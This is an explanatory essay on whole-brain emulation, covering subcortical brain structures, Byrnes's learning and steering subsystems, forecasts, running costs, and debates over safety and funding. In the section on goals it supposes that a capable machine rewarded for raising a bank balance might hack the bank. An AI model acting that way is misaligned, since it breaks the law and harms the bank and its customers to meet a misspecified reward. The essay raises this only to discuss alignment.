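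Hydranencephaly rarely destroys the whole cortex, and the surviving pieces could be responsible for some of this behaviour, but Merker doubts it. Some visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex rarely does, yet the children usually hear better than they see. The condition often damages the optic nerve, which could explain their poor sight, but their hearing is good evidence that the brainstem can process sound without auditory cortex. Pathologists have also found that surviving cortex can be scarred or abnormal, and it may have lost its connections to the thalamus.

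Much of the evidence also comes from parents, who may see more meaning in a child's reactions than a stranger would, and nobody ran controlled tests during Merker's week with the families. But the children's severe movement disorders could hide abilities they have. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* reports an objection from the philosopher Matthias Michel, who argues that people often respond to things without being conscious of them. In blindsight, for instance, people with damaged visual cortex react to objects they insist they can't see.

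Whether the children in these accounts are conscious matters greatly for their care, but less for building machine intelligence. Emotional reactions and simple learning evidently need little or no cortex. The children don't speak or make elaborate plans, so the cases give no reason to think that subcortical tissue alone could support human-level thought.

### People born without a cerebellum

Some people are born with almost no cerebellum, and their cases are commonly taken to show that it is dispensable. Byrnes says in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that people without a cerebellum can live independently and hold a job, and concludes that machine intelligence could probably do without one too.

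In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call the idea that such people have normal abilities a "neuromyth". They write that every well-studied case involved problems with movement, such as late walking and slurred speech, and with thinking, such as late language, descriptions of low intelligence and poor results at school. More severe malformations of the cerebellum generally go with worse outcomes, and children whose cerebellum is damaged by premature birth or tumour treatment often have lasting difficulties.

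Both claims could be true. A person can have serious difficulties and still hold a job, and nearly all these people have far more general intelligence than any other animal. It is also hard to know how much of their difficulty the missing cerebellum causes. Premature birth and cancer treatment can harm other parts of the brain, and whatever disrupted the cerebellum's development may have affected the cortex as well. But a brain that grows up without a cerebellum has years to compensate, so removing the cerebellum from a copy of an adult brain might do more harm than these cases suggest.

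Cerebellar damage in adults disrupts the timing and coordination of movement, speech and sentence comprehension, but it doesn't cause paralysis or loss of language. Fiez and Stoodley suggest that the cerebellum learns internal models. In movement, a forward model predicts the result of a command, and an inverse model computes the command that would produce a desired result. If similar models operate on thoughts, the cerebellum could make thinking faster and more fluent without storing the knowledge involved. Fiez and Stoodley acknowledge that the evidence linking cerebellar damage to particular cognitive problems is mixed, especially in adults. Many patients score normally on standard tests, though these tests may fail to detect slower or less fluent thinking.

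### Small injuries to the brainstem

A brainstem injury can leave the cortex intact but unable to do anything useful. In the late 1940s, Moruzzi and Magoun found that stimulating small groups of cells in an animal's midbrain and in the pons just below it activated the entire cortex. Experimental damage to the same areas could make animals sleepy or even comatose, according to Merker. In people, damage to certain parts of the brainstem eliminates consciousness.

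These injuries are the closest thing to a test of whether the cortex can function without support from below, and they indicate that it can't. But they don't show how much the brainstem computes. Cutting a computer's power cable also stops the computer, even though the cable performs no calculations. Scientific American presents this question as the main dispute between neuroscientists who think the cortex produces consciousness and those who think deeper tissue does. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but treats conscious experience as a separate matter. If the brainstem mainly supplies an activating signal, engineers might be able to imitate it by releasing simulated neuromodulators over the emulated cortex, although they would have to know which ones to release and when.

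Thompson and colleagues damaged different parts of rats' brains and gave the animals a varied set of learning tests. Merker reports that damage to some areas caused deficits on every test. These areas included the basal ganglia, part of the thalamus, the superior colliculus and parts of the brainstem. Thompson called them a "general learning system". The results suggest that subcortical tissue does more for a rat than activate its cortex, though a rat that is drowsy, clumsy or unmotivated could also fail a wide range of tests.

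### Learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal until it has learned something. He compares it to an artificial neural network with random initial settings, or to a blank flash drive. This learning subsystem consists of the cortex (including the hippocampus), the striatum and the cerebellum. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, along with parts of the pallidum. It works from birth and signals to the learning subsystem what is worth learning. The thalamus doesn't clearly belong to either subsystem, but Byrnes thinks it mostly helps to run the cortex's algorithms.

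The 90% figure roughly agrees with the weights that Azevedo and colleagues measured. But the "rest of brain" category in neuron counts includes the striatum, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem, so the steering subsystem could be smaller than that category.

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a company's software that encodes specific rules, such as which tax forms to attach for a customer in California. Animals need many rules of this kind, such as getting goosebumps when cold and finding food more rewarding when hungry. Some rules act directly on behaviour. A circuit in a mouse's brainstem, for example, detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which could be a diving bird, and makes the mouse run. Other rules send rewards to the learning subsystem, so similar learning algorithms can lead a squirrel to bury nuts and a person to seek status.

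The brain processes sights, sounds and tastes twice, once in the cortex and once in subcortical tissue, because innate responses need detectors that exist before the animal learns anything. Learning determines which neurons in the visual cortex respond to a diving bird, so genes can't connect those neurons to an escape circuit. The superior colliculus has a fixed design, so genes can connect its detectors to fixed responses.

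The same problem arises in reverse with rewards. People feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, but no gene can specify a neuron for "colleague". According to the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors, which are probably located mostly in the striatum and neighbouring areas. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal from activity in the cortex:

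1. Something triggers an innate response. A baby laughs, for instance, when tickling combines a hint of danger with signs of safety.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many cortical neurons and strengthens its connections from those that were active just before the laugh.
3. Later, similar thoughts activate the assessor before anything has triggered the innate response.
4. The steering subsystem receives that prediction and can respond to it, so that a joke eventually produces laughter without any tickling.

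Byrnes suspects there are hundreds or thousands of these circuits. Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but points to some supporting evidence. Fruit flies have about 20 types of dopamine neuron, which send different teaching signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. In young songbirds, certain dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a note matches an adult tutor's song, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. Together, these findings show that brains can have many teaching signals and can calculate rewards from memories, though not that human brains contain Thought Assessors.

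### Evidence from newborns and random wiring

If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, other tissue must produce everything useful that a newborn does. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it gradually over the first year and beyond. They also argue that researchers often credit the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. Babies with hydranencephaly, who have hardly any cortex, can seem normal for months, which fits this account well.

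Byrnes acknowledges that babies' behaviour is hard to interpret. Some famous results may be wrong, such as the claim in many books that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb. It is also hard to tell which part of a baby's brain is controlling its behaviour.

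If the cortex does little at birth, that could be because it has not yet learned or because it is still developing. Human teeth, for example, appear months after birth without any learning. Blumberg and Adolph's evidence that cortical control arrives late is compatible with either explanation.

Byrnes addresses this more directly with an argument from random wiring. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, each of which combines a few incoming signals. He thinks chance determines which signals reach which cell within a small neighbourhood. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte (8 billion bits) of information. Even if all of it described granule cells, there would be less than a sixth of a bit for each, which isn't enough to specify their individual connections. Random mixing can still be useful because some combinations will happen to be informative, but downstream cells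 can find those only by learning. Genetically identical flies have different connections in the mushroom body, as this argument predicts. The argument is strongest for the cerebellum and parts of the hippocampus. It applies less to the neocortex as a whole, since Byrnes says only some neocortical areas have this kind of cell.

He admits that he is confident mostly because he has assumed for years that these areas learn from scratch and keeps finding satisfying explanations of how the brain works. This is weak evidence, because a broad assumption can fit many facts without being true.

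### Where the brain's cell types are

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) discusses recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort cells by the genes active in them. The atlases contain thousands of types of neuron, with the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Within the cortex, striatum or cerebellum, different areas mostly repeat the same types with modest variations. Neuroscientists once expected the cortex, which they saw as the seat of higher thought, to have an enormous variety of cells, and one estimate put the number of cortical cell types at 1,000.

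The preprint proposes that this pattern reflects Byrnes's two subsystems. The number of cell types in a region, T, would depend on its number of neurons, N, as follows:

T = c × Nᵇ

Here c is a constant. In the learning subsystem b is below 1, so the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons. In the steering subsystem b is above 1, so the number of types grows faster. If, for illustration, b were 0.3 in one region and 1.2 in another, ten times as many neurons would mean about twice as many types in the first region and about 16 times as many in the second.

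A learning algorithm can store more if it has more copies of the same parts, much as engineers improve a neural network by making it larger. Innate behaviour instead needs parts designed for particular jobs. Swallowing, for example, requires an animal to activate dozens of muscles in the head in the right order, without inhaling its food. Researchers have produced thirst, itching, nausea and the feeling of isolation in rodents by stimulating specific groups of cells in the steering subsystem. Surgeons have produced despair, shame and extreme generosity in people by stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus.

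This is good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits. It is weaker evidence that the cortex learns from scratch, because tissue that controls swallowing, breathing and body temperature would need many cell types whatever the cortex did. A few cell types connected in different ways could also hold plenty of innate structure, and cortical areas are not exact copies of one another, as the Allen Institute's comparison of two areas showed. The thalamus complicates the argument too, because it is among the most diverse regions but the preprint doesn't assign it to either subsystem.

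The atlases suggest that the brain outside the cortex and cerebellum is harder to emulate than its size implies. Including it would add few neurons to a copy of the human cortex, but researchers would have to work out the behavior of many rare cell types. The oxytocin neurons of the hypothalamus, just one of these types, took decades to explain.

### The reptilian brain and other objections

Byrnes and the 2026 preprint both say their division into two subsystems depends on what tissue computes, not on when it evolved. This distinguishes it from Paul MacLean's discredited "triune brain" theory, which it sounds like. In the 1960s and 1970s, MacLean described a brain in which evolution had added an emotional layer to a reptilian core, then put the rational neocortex on top. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had early versions of all three, and Byrnes calls the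 theory "rubbish". Byrnes and the preprint also reject the idea that steering is only for base urges, and the preprint counts compassion and curiosity among the innate drives.

Byrnes still attributes the differences in intelligence between species mostly to the learning subsystem. He notes that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. The pattern is suggestive, but the comparison of horses with chimpanzees showed that such shares are an unreliable guide to intelligence.

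Merker goes further in objecting to cortex-centred accounts. He thinks a system in the upper brainstem, centred on the superior colliculus, decides what the animal does next by combining information about the world, the body and the animal's needs. On this view, the cortex supplies rich information for the decision but does not make it. Merker notes that stimulating the midbrain and the area just above it tends to produce whole, natural-looking actions such as exploring or fighting, while stimulation elsewhere more often produces fragments of actions. He also suggests that people can keep only a few things in mind at once because everything they attend to has to pass through this system, which has limited capacity.

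If he is right, a copied neocortex might contain much knowledge but be unable to settle on a single action. But his theory remains a minority view, and the forum essay on decorticate rats calls his evidence "more evocative than substantial". Decorticate animals show that a brainstem can choose actions without a cortex, but they don't show that it makes the final choice when a human cortex is present.

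Fiez and Stoodley criticise cortex-centred research on more practical grounds. Many brain-imaging studies described as whole-brain miss part of the cerebellum or use software that removes it by default. Researchers also demand stronger evidence before accepting that activity there relates to thinking rather than movement. The shortage of evidence for the cerebellum's role in thought therefore partly results from how researchers have looked for it.

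Other critics object that Byrnes attributes too little innate ability to the cortex. He names Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists, who think evolution built specialised mental abilities into it. The studies of people born blind and of rewired ferrets give this view some support, because both suggest that areas of cortex aren't fully interchangeable.

Byrnes can accept nearly all of this, because his hypothesis allows for innate rules, settings and wiring. He writes that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would count as learning from scratch. To refute him, someone would have to show that the cortex produces useful output before it has learned to, which is difficult if learning can begin in the womb. The amount of innate detail matters more than the label to an engineer who wants to grow a new cortex, because the engineer would have to find and reproduce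 that detail whichever side is right.

### What a copied neocortex would lack

A machine with only a copied neocortex would lack at least the following:

| Missing tissue | What the machine would lose | What engineers could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem arousal systems | Signals that keep the cortex active | Simulated neuromodulators |
| Thalamus | Most sensory input, and some links between cortical areas | Artificial sensors for the input, but probably a copy for the links |
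| Hypothalamus and other steering tissue | Drives, rewards and innate reflexes | Programmed rewards and a simpler body |
| Striatum | Help with starting actions and, if Byrnes is right, learned predictions of reward | Reinforcement-learning software, or a copy |
| Hippocampus | The ability to form some new memories | Memory software, or a copy |
| Cerebellum | Fast, well-timed movement and perhaps thought | Control software |

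Some of these substitutes would be fairly easy to make. A machine that runs on a computer doesn't need to swallow, vomit or shiver, so its builders could leave out much of the brainstem's most complicated circuitry. Robots already move without a copied cerebellum. The simulated flies also walked with artificial controllers in place of a nerve cord, so their walking revealed little about the brain model.

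Drives are harder because nobody knows which ones intelligence requires. Byrnes suggests curiosity and an innate tendency to attend to people, especially their speech. Curiosity alone might not be enough, since a curious machine could spend for ever finding patterns in clouds. Both drives look feasible to program, since AI researchers have already built curiosity into game-playing systems and software can easily recognise human speech. Byrnes thinks the machine may need these drives only early on, because a mind that knows enough will seek information whenever it is useful.

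He doesn't think intelligence needs the other human instincts, such as hunger, fear of spiders or sympathy. His main evidence is that some people with very unusual social instincts, including high-functioning sociopaths, are clearly intelligent. This shows that intelligence can survive large changes in social instincts, but not that it could develop without any. He notes that even sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than toys.

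A machine still needs some source of goals. Jeff Hawkins argues that a neocortex has no motives of its own, and Byrnes paraphrases him as comparing it to a map on a table. Byrnes agrees, but replies that nobody plans to build a neocortex and leave it unused. Whoever makes it useful will have to add rewards, and the machine's behaviour will depend on which ones they choose. For instance, if a programmer rewarded it for increasing a bank balance, a sufficiently capable machine might hack the bank.

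The substitutes also have to suit the cortex that uses them. A new cortex could learn to use whatever sensors and rewards its builders gave it, much as the ferrets' auditory cortex adapted to signals from the eyes. But an adult's cortex has spent decades adjusting to one particular striatum, thalamus and brainstem. It might be unable to interpret signals in an unfamiliar form, or those signals might slowly overwrite what it had learned. The striatum and hippocampus also hold learned content that no generic program could replace. Anyone copying an adult would therefore do better to copy these parts along with the neocortex, and to use substitutes only for the body and its reflexes. Including these parts would add little tissue.

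## Emulation compared with other routes to machine intelligence

Whole-brain emulation raises three separate questions: whether anyone can emulate a human brain, whether an emulation would arrive before other AI of human ability, and whether to fund the work. The answer on funding doesn't follow from the other two, because a project could come second and still help medicine, or succeed technically and do more harm than good.

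### The case for copying a brain

Emulation is attractive partly because it might not need a theory of intelligence. If Byrnes is wrong and builders can copy a brain without understanding it, progress will depend mainly on better microscopes, data and computers rather than on an unpredictable conceptual breakthrough. Sandberg and Bostrom drew this contrast in 2008, writing that emulation, unlike AI, looked achievable by extrapolating from the technology of the time.

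An emulation would also start with a person's skills. In Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, employers train one emulation to do a job and then copy it a million times. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives speed as another reason emulations could become powerful, since faster hardware might let them think faster than people.

The other main argument for emulation is that a faithful copy of a kind and sensible person should already be kind and sensible. Developers of ordinary AI, by contrast, have to get a system to pursue the goals they intend, a problem known as alignment, and their methods are imperfect. People could also make many copies of someone they trust to supervise other AI systems or do safety research.

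In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicted that fast, cheap copying would make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Emulations keen to copy themselves would soon outnumber the rest. He expected most emulations to value life even when it was hard or short, and wages to fall while total wealth rose. So even if the first emulation had good values, its descendants might not.

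### Forecasts for a human emulation

Hanson expected emulation to come first mainly because progress in AI seemed slow. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he described asking researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come towards human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total, whereas he thought cheap emulations could exist within perhaps a century.

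In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many possible futures with different assumptions about funding, scanning, neuroscience and computing power. He found a significant chance that emulation would arrive before 2064, provided it was feasible. In the simulations where it arrived early, a coarse model was usually good enough. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an online FAQ, gives his median date as 2064.

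More recent forecasts are similar. Schons suggests the late 2040s for a first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls this optimistic and conditional on success with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. His margin of error is 20 to 50 years, which extends the forecast to the 2090s. For a mouse, he suggests the 2030s and about $1 billion, though it could take ten years longer and cost ten times as much.

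In May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated that human emulation is "likely a few decades away" and that emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish are three to eight years away. This estimate is hardly independent of the survey led by Schons, because Anton Arkhipov, who works at the institute, co-wrote that survey. Sandberg also contributed to the survey.

Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, since its builders would have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would be enough for machine intelligence. But the date he predicts assumes that several untested steps all work, so it is better evidence of what specialists consider plausible than of when the first emulation will be built.

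### AI built without brain data in late 2026

Forecasts for emulation have moved little since 2014, while other AI has advanced far faster than Hanson's researchers expected. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, found that the proof contained a completely new construction.

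AI has also improved at ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) compared AI agents' work on real freelance projects with that of human professionals. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. By 9 November 2026, a model described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) had reached 41.3%.

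Neuroscience has influenced AI research. Asterisk notes that DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games borrowed the idea of replaying past experience from research on the hippocampus. But the transformer, the design behind large language models, draws little on neuroscience.

AI developers have built very capable systems by training large networks, without a complete theory of intelligence. This weakens the first argument for emulation, which was that copying a brain once seemed the only way to get intelligence without such a theory. An emulation that arrived in the 2040s would also have to compete with the AI of the 2040s.

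### How soon an emulation could follow human-level AI

The most detailed attempt to work through the consequences is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo by a forum user called djbinder. It draws mainly on the 2025 survey, and djbinder used Anthropic's Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing. The memo covers only the period when developers first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and then go beyond it.

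The author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, so it would almost certainly come before a human emulation. An advanced AI could then speed up the remaining work on emulation, but much of that work is physical and has to happen in order:

| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
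| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, then check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months | Any mistake means another round |
| Scan a human brain and reconstruct it | 2 to 4 months | Tissue preparation alone takes weeks |

Together these come to between 7 and 20 months. The author thinks six months is possible if everything works the first time, but that more than a year is likelier. Builders couldn't safely skip the mouse, because scanning destroys the brain. If they later found they had failed to label an important protein, they couldn't label it and scan the same brain again.

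Scanning a human brain looks more feasible with expansion microscopy than with electron microscopy. Expansion microscopy could image the whole brain in a year with about 16,000 microscopes, whose parts would cost $1 to $2 billion in total. This assumes that engineers can combine the speed of today's fastest optics with the finer resolution of slower instruments, which nobody has yet done.

The first step is the least certain. A million measurements of cultured neurons would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion, but nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. Without the rules for plasticity, the copy could think for seconds or minutes but couldn't learn. The author suspects that Schons's late-2040s forecast is for such a copy, although Schons lists plasticity among the things any viable emulation must include.

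The conclusion that emulation comes second seems solid, because it holds even if these numbers are far off. The length of the delay is much less certain. The memo's author admits not trying hard to think of scanning methods that a superintelligent AI might invent, and much larger funding before AGI could also bring emulation forward.

### What an emulated worker would cost

Running the copy would also take a lot of computation. The memo starts from the survey's more detailed model, which needs 14 quintillion operations per second for a human brain, about 40 times the upper figure obtained by scaling up from a mouse. Synapses account for 98% of those operations. Updating each synapse only when a spike arrives, and storing numbers less precisely, would cut the total to between 0.3 and 1 quintillion operations per second.

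Memory then becomes the main constraint, since the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active. The memo's central estimate is that an emulation would need 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

The emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of human-equivalent work would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, which is 40 to 200 times less. For a 2,000-word document, the memo compares several hours of emulation with a few cents' worth of language model output, which makes emulation about a million times more expensive. The supply of chips would also limit the number of emulations. The memo estimates that the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026,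 enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else.

These prices could be too high or too low. The central estimate assumes that builders can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested. Without that assumption, the cost is about $80,000 an hour. Newer chips have more memory, so about 7,000 Blackwell Ultras, with 288 gigabytes each, would be enough for the central case, but each would cost more to rent.

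A much larger saving might come from distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. Fifteen H100s can reach that speed for $30 an hour, less than the professional earns. So the comparison with human wages depends almost entirely on whether distillation works.

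The author expects it to work for a few seconds of behaviour but doubts that it could capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years. Collecting the training data might require running a copied person for years, which raises moral problems.

Even a cheap emulation would have to beat purpose-built AI. Brains evolved under severe physical limits, and much of their activity serves tasks unrelated to abstract thought. A faithful copy would inherit all of this, while AI developers can discard whatever doesn't help. For most work, this is a stronger argument against emulation than current hardware prices.

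### Whether a copied person would be safer

An emulation might still be worth building if people could trust it more than an AI, but the memo gives reasons to doubt that they could. Drugs, sleep loss and small genetic differences all change how people think and feel, so slight errors in the emulation's learning rules could change its personality. The copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would face circumstances no human has faced, and its makers would have less practice testing it than AI developers have testing their own systems.

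Some people hope to start with an emulation and gradually make it more intelligent, so that the result is both superhuman and humane. But if a small chemical change can alter someone's character, a large increase in intelligence probably would too. The plan would also require everyone else to stop improving ordinary AI in the meantime.

A more modest idea is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. According to the memo, however, language models already contain a detailed picture of those values, and researchers can interview living people without killing them. This is only a partial answer, because a system can describe kindness accurately without being kind. An emulation would help researchers study what makes a person act on a value, but they would have to know how to find that in billions of neurons.

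Schons began working on emulation hoping to make AI safer, but says he is now less certain because AI is developing so quickly. *Digital people could make AI safer* raises a similar doubt about timing, but adds that the neuroscience might be useful earlier, for instance in high-bandwidth links between brains and computers.

Emulation also raises the question of what people would owe an emulated mind. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Copying a trusted person thousands of times to do safety work might reduce the first danger but risk mistreating the copies. The memo's calculations do not include moral status.

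### The memo's cost-benefit estimate

The memo ends with an estimate of how much $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). The estimate covers only one scenario, in which governments agree to a worldwide moratorium on further AI development and emulations have time to arrive and help.

The first step is to estimate how much time an extra $100 million would save. If AGI is five years away, the field will spend about $250 million anyway, and all the work done by then might bring emulation forward by one month. The extra $100 million would be about 30% of total spending, so it would account for 0.3 months of that gain. The estimate is much the same if AGI is 3 or 10 years away, because with more time the field achieves more but the extra money is a smaller share of the total.

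The time saved matters only if the moratorium would have collapsed during it. Suppose the chance of collapse is h each month, emulations take T months to build, and the money saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

V = hΔe^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, it comes to 0.9%. The author uses 0.3% because the real rate of collapse probably wouldn't be the one that gives the highest value.

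The remaining inputs are a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10% chance that a moratorium is politically possible if so, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in risk if emulations arrive in time. Multiplying everything gives

0.003 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.000003

So spending $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million. The author thinks this probably isn't cost-effective, but that spending $10 million might be, because the first few projects would achieve the most per dollar.

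If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people now alive, reducing its risk by three in a million is equivalent to saving 24,000 lives, at about $4,200 each. Governments often spend far more than that to prevent a death. The memo's conclusion therefore makes sense only when compared with other ways of reducing the same risk, which its author evidently thinks are better.

The inputs are mostly guesses, as the author says. Raising the chance that emulations are useful and the chance of a moratorium from 10% to 30% each would make the result nine times larger. Someone who thinks emulations could be dangerous would need to subtract something for that risk. The estimate also does not include scientific or medical benefits.

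### Partial emulation and brain-inspired AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives a reason the whole estimate could be negative. Its author accepts that a true human emulation might be very good for humanity. But a project would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one type of neuron learns, or a working patch of cortex. AI companies could use these to build more powerful systems that have some human abilities but no human concern for others. Because this danger comes before the benefit, a project that stalls halfway does net harm, and a project this difficult will probably stall.

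Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make matters worse, because engineers can train an incomplete copy of a brain to perform well without making it more human.

Investors are already funding brain-inspired AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build such AI and have it use much less power than language models. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, Flourish's long-term bet is that neuroscientists and AI researchers can find the brain's core algorithm together. The $500 million it reportedly raised is more than ten times the 2026 memo's estimate of annual funding for emulation research.

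The memo's author considers the risk negligible. Neuroscience has contributed perhaps 3% of recent AI progress, and $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, so the money would bring AGI forward by less than a day for every year until it arrives. But this is an average based on the past, and the argument about partial emulation concerns a project close to success. No project has ever been that close, so the historical record is weak evidence about what such a project would do.

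Steven Byrnes, commenting on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, agrees that a project aimed at full emulation would probably do harm, but he makes an exception for connectomics. Thousands of small studies have already examined the cortex's repeating circuits, so he thinks a map of the whole brain would mostly record what one animal had learned and reveal little more about how the cortex learns.

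Byrnes says that the steering subsystem has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate the work would take centuries. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to examine first, though it wouldn't replace these studies. Some of those groups may explain why people care about one another, and engineers could then try to give an AI similar drives. Byrnes argues that this knowledge is hardly needed to build AGI, so AI companies are unlikely to produce it on their own.

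The post's author replies that many people have promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration, with bad results, and that funders should be strongly suspicious from the start because they can't reliably tell the good projects from the others. The author adds that work on drives might be harmless because it avoids the hardest parts of alignment. Byrnes answers that a bad track record is a reason to examine such arguments carefully, and that refusing any risk of acceleration would rule out nearly all published alignment research. They disagree mainly about priorities. The post's author wants above all to delay AGI, while Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it forever and wants to prepare for it.

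Byrnes makes the better case on connectomics, at least for the hypothalamus and brainstem, because he can explain what we would learn from a map and why little of it would help someone build a more capable AI. The map's value for alignment is more doubtful, since it depends on AGI having its own learning and steering subsystems, as Byrnes expects. Asterisk points out that if large language models are enough for AGI, his account of the brain has little relevance to AI safety, and the results of late 2026 make that more likely. Even for brain-like AI, a method that keeps humans considerate might fail in something far more intelligent.

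### Emulation as a hedge

The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes emulation, has published an argument for emulation that doesn't depend on it reaching AGI first. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected higher spending, better chips and better algorithms to increase effective computing power more than ten-billion-fold over the decade, compared with 10 to 30 times in a decade of ordinary hardware progress. He thought this expansion was a one-off, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending once a single computing cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, progress could become very slow.

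Koene concludes that AGI would then depend on new ideas, and that some of them might have to come from the human brain. He prefers whole-brain emulation to neuroscience in general because he thinks intelligence depends on several algorithms working together in different parts of the brain. Researchers who study only the visual cortex or the hippocampus would miss how these algorithms work together. An emulation based on a scan of one brain would also let researchers follow a single thought from beginning to end, and so test causes instead of correlations.

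The hedge makes sense because a stall in AI would leave time for a project that takes decades. But a stall looks less likely than it did in 2024. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that better algorithms have recently contributed more to AI's capabilities than anything else. A limit on spending might therefore slow progress less than Koene feared, though Aschenbrenner expected algorithmic gains to slow too.

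Koene's hedge also conflicts with the argument about partial emulation. Koene wants the brain's algorithms to be available if ordinary AI stalls, but that is when someone who fears AGI would most want them to stay unknown.

### Uses in science and medicine

Other uses don't depend on when AGI arrives. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which reproduces the survey's summary, describes accurate emulations as combining the control of a computer model with the realism of a living brain. A scientist could silence the same neuron in a thousand identical copies, or undo an experiment and run it again. The Allen Institute hopes for insights into Alzheimer's disease, ALS and addiction, and for quicker tests of whether new drugs are safe and effective. Schons suggests running some mental health experiments on a computer first. Asterisk proposes that depression, addiction and obsessive-compulsive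 disorder are partly failures of the brain's internal rewards. If so, maps of the steering subsystem could also help psychiatrists.

Some of these uses are much closer to being practical than others. The fly model already makes useful predictions about feeding, but drug testing is far more demanding because many psychiatric drugs act on receptors and neuromodulators that today's large models leave out. A brain model also can't show a drug's effects on other organs, such as the liver.

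Most of this work doesn't need a human emulation, so smaller projects make sense for funders who care about science. Schons proposes spending around $100 million to record and scan several whole insect or fish brains and build models from them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* argues that any new funder could therefore have an unusually large effect. People in the field have an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible for a sum like $100 million. The 2026 memo warns that a billion dollars would be harder to use, because new laboratories take years to build and staff.

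Schons's proposal would also test how well structure predicts function before anyone funds a mouse or human emulation. A funder whose main concern is AI safety might instead start with a mammal's hypothalamus and brainstem. These parts are small, so a team could map them long before it finished the cortex.
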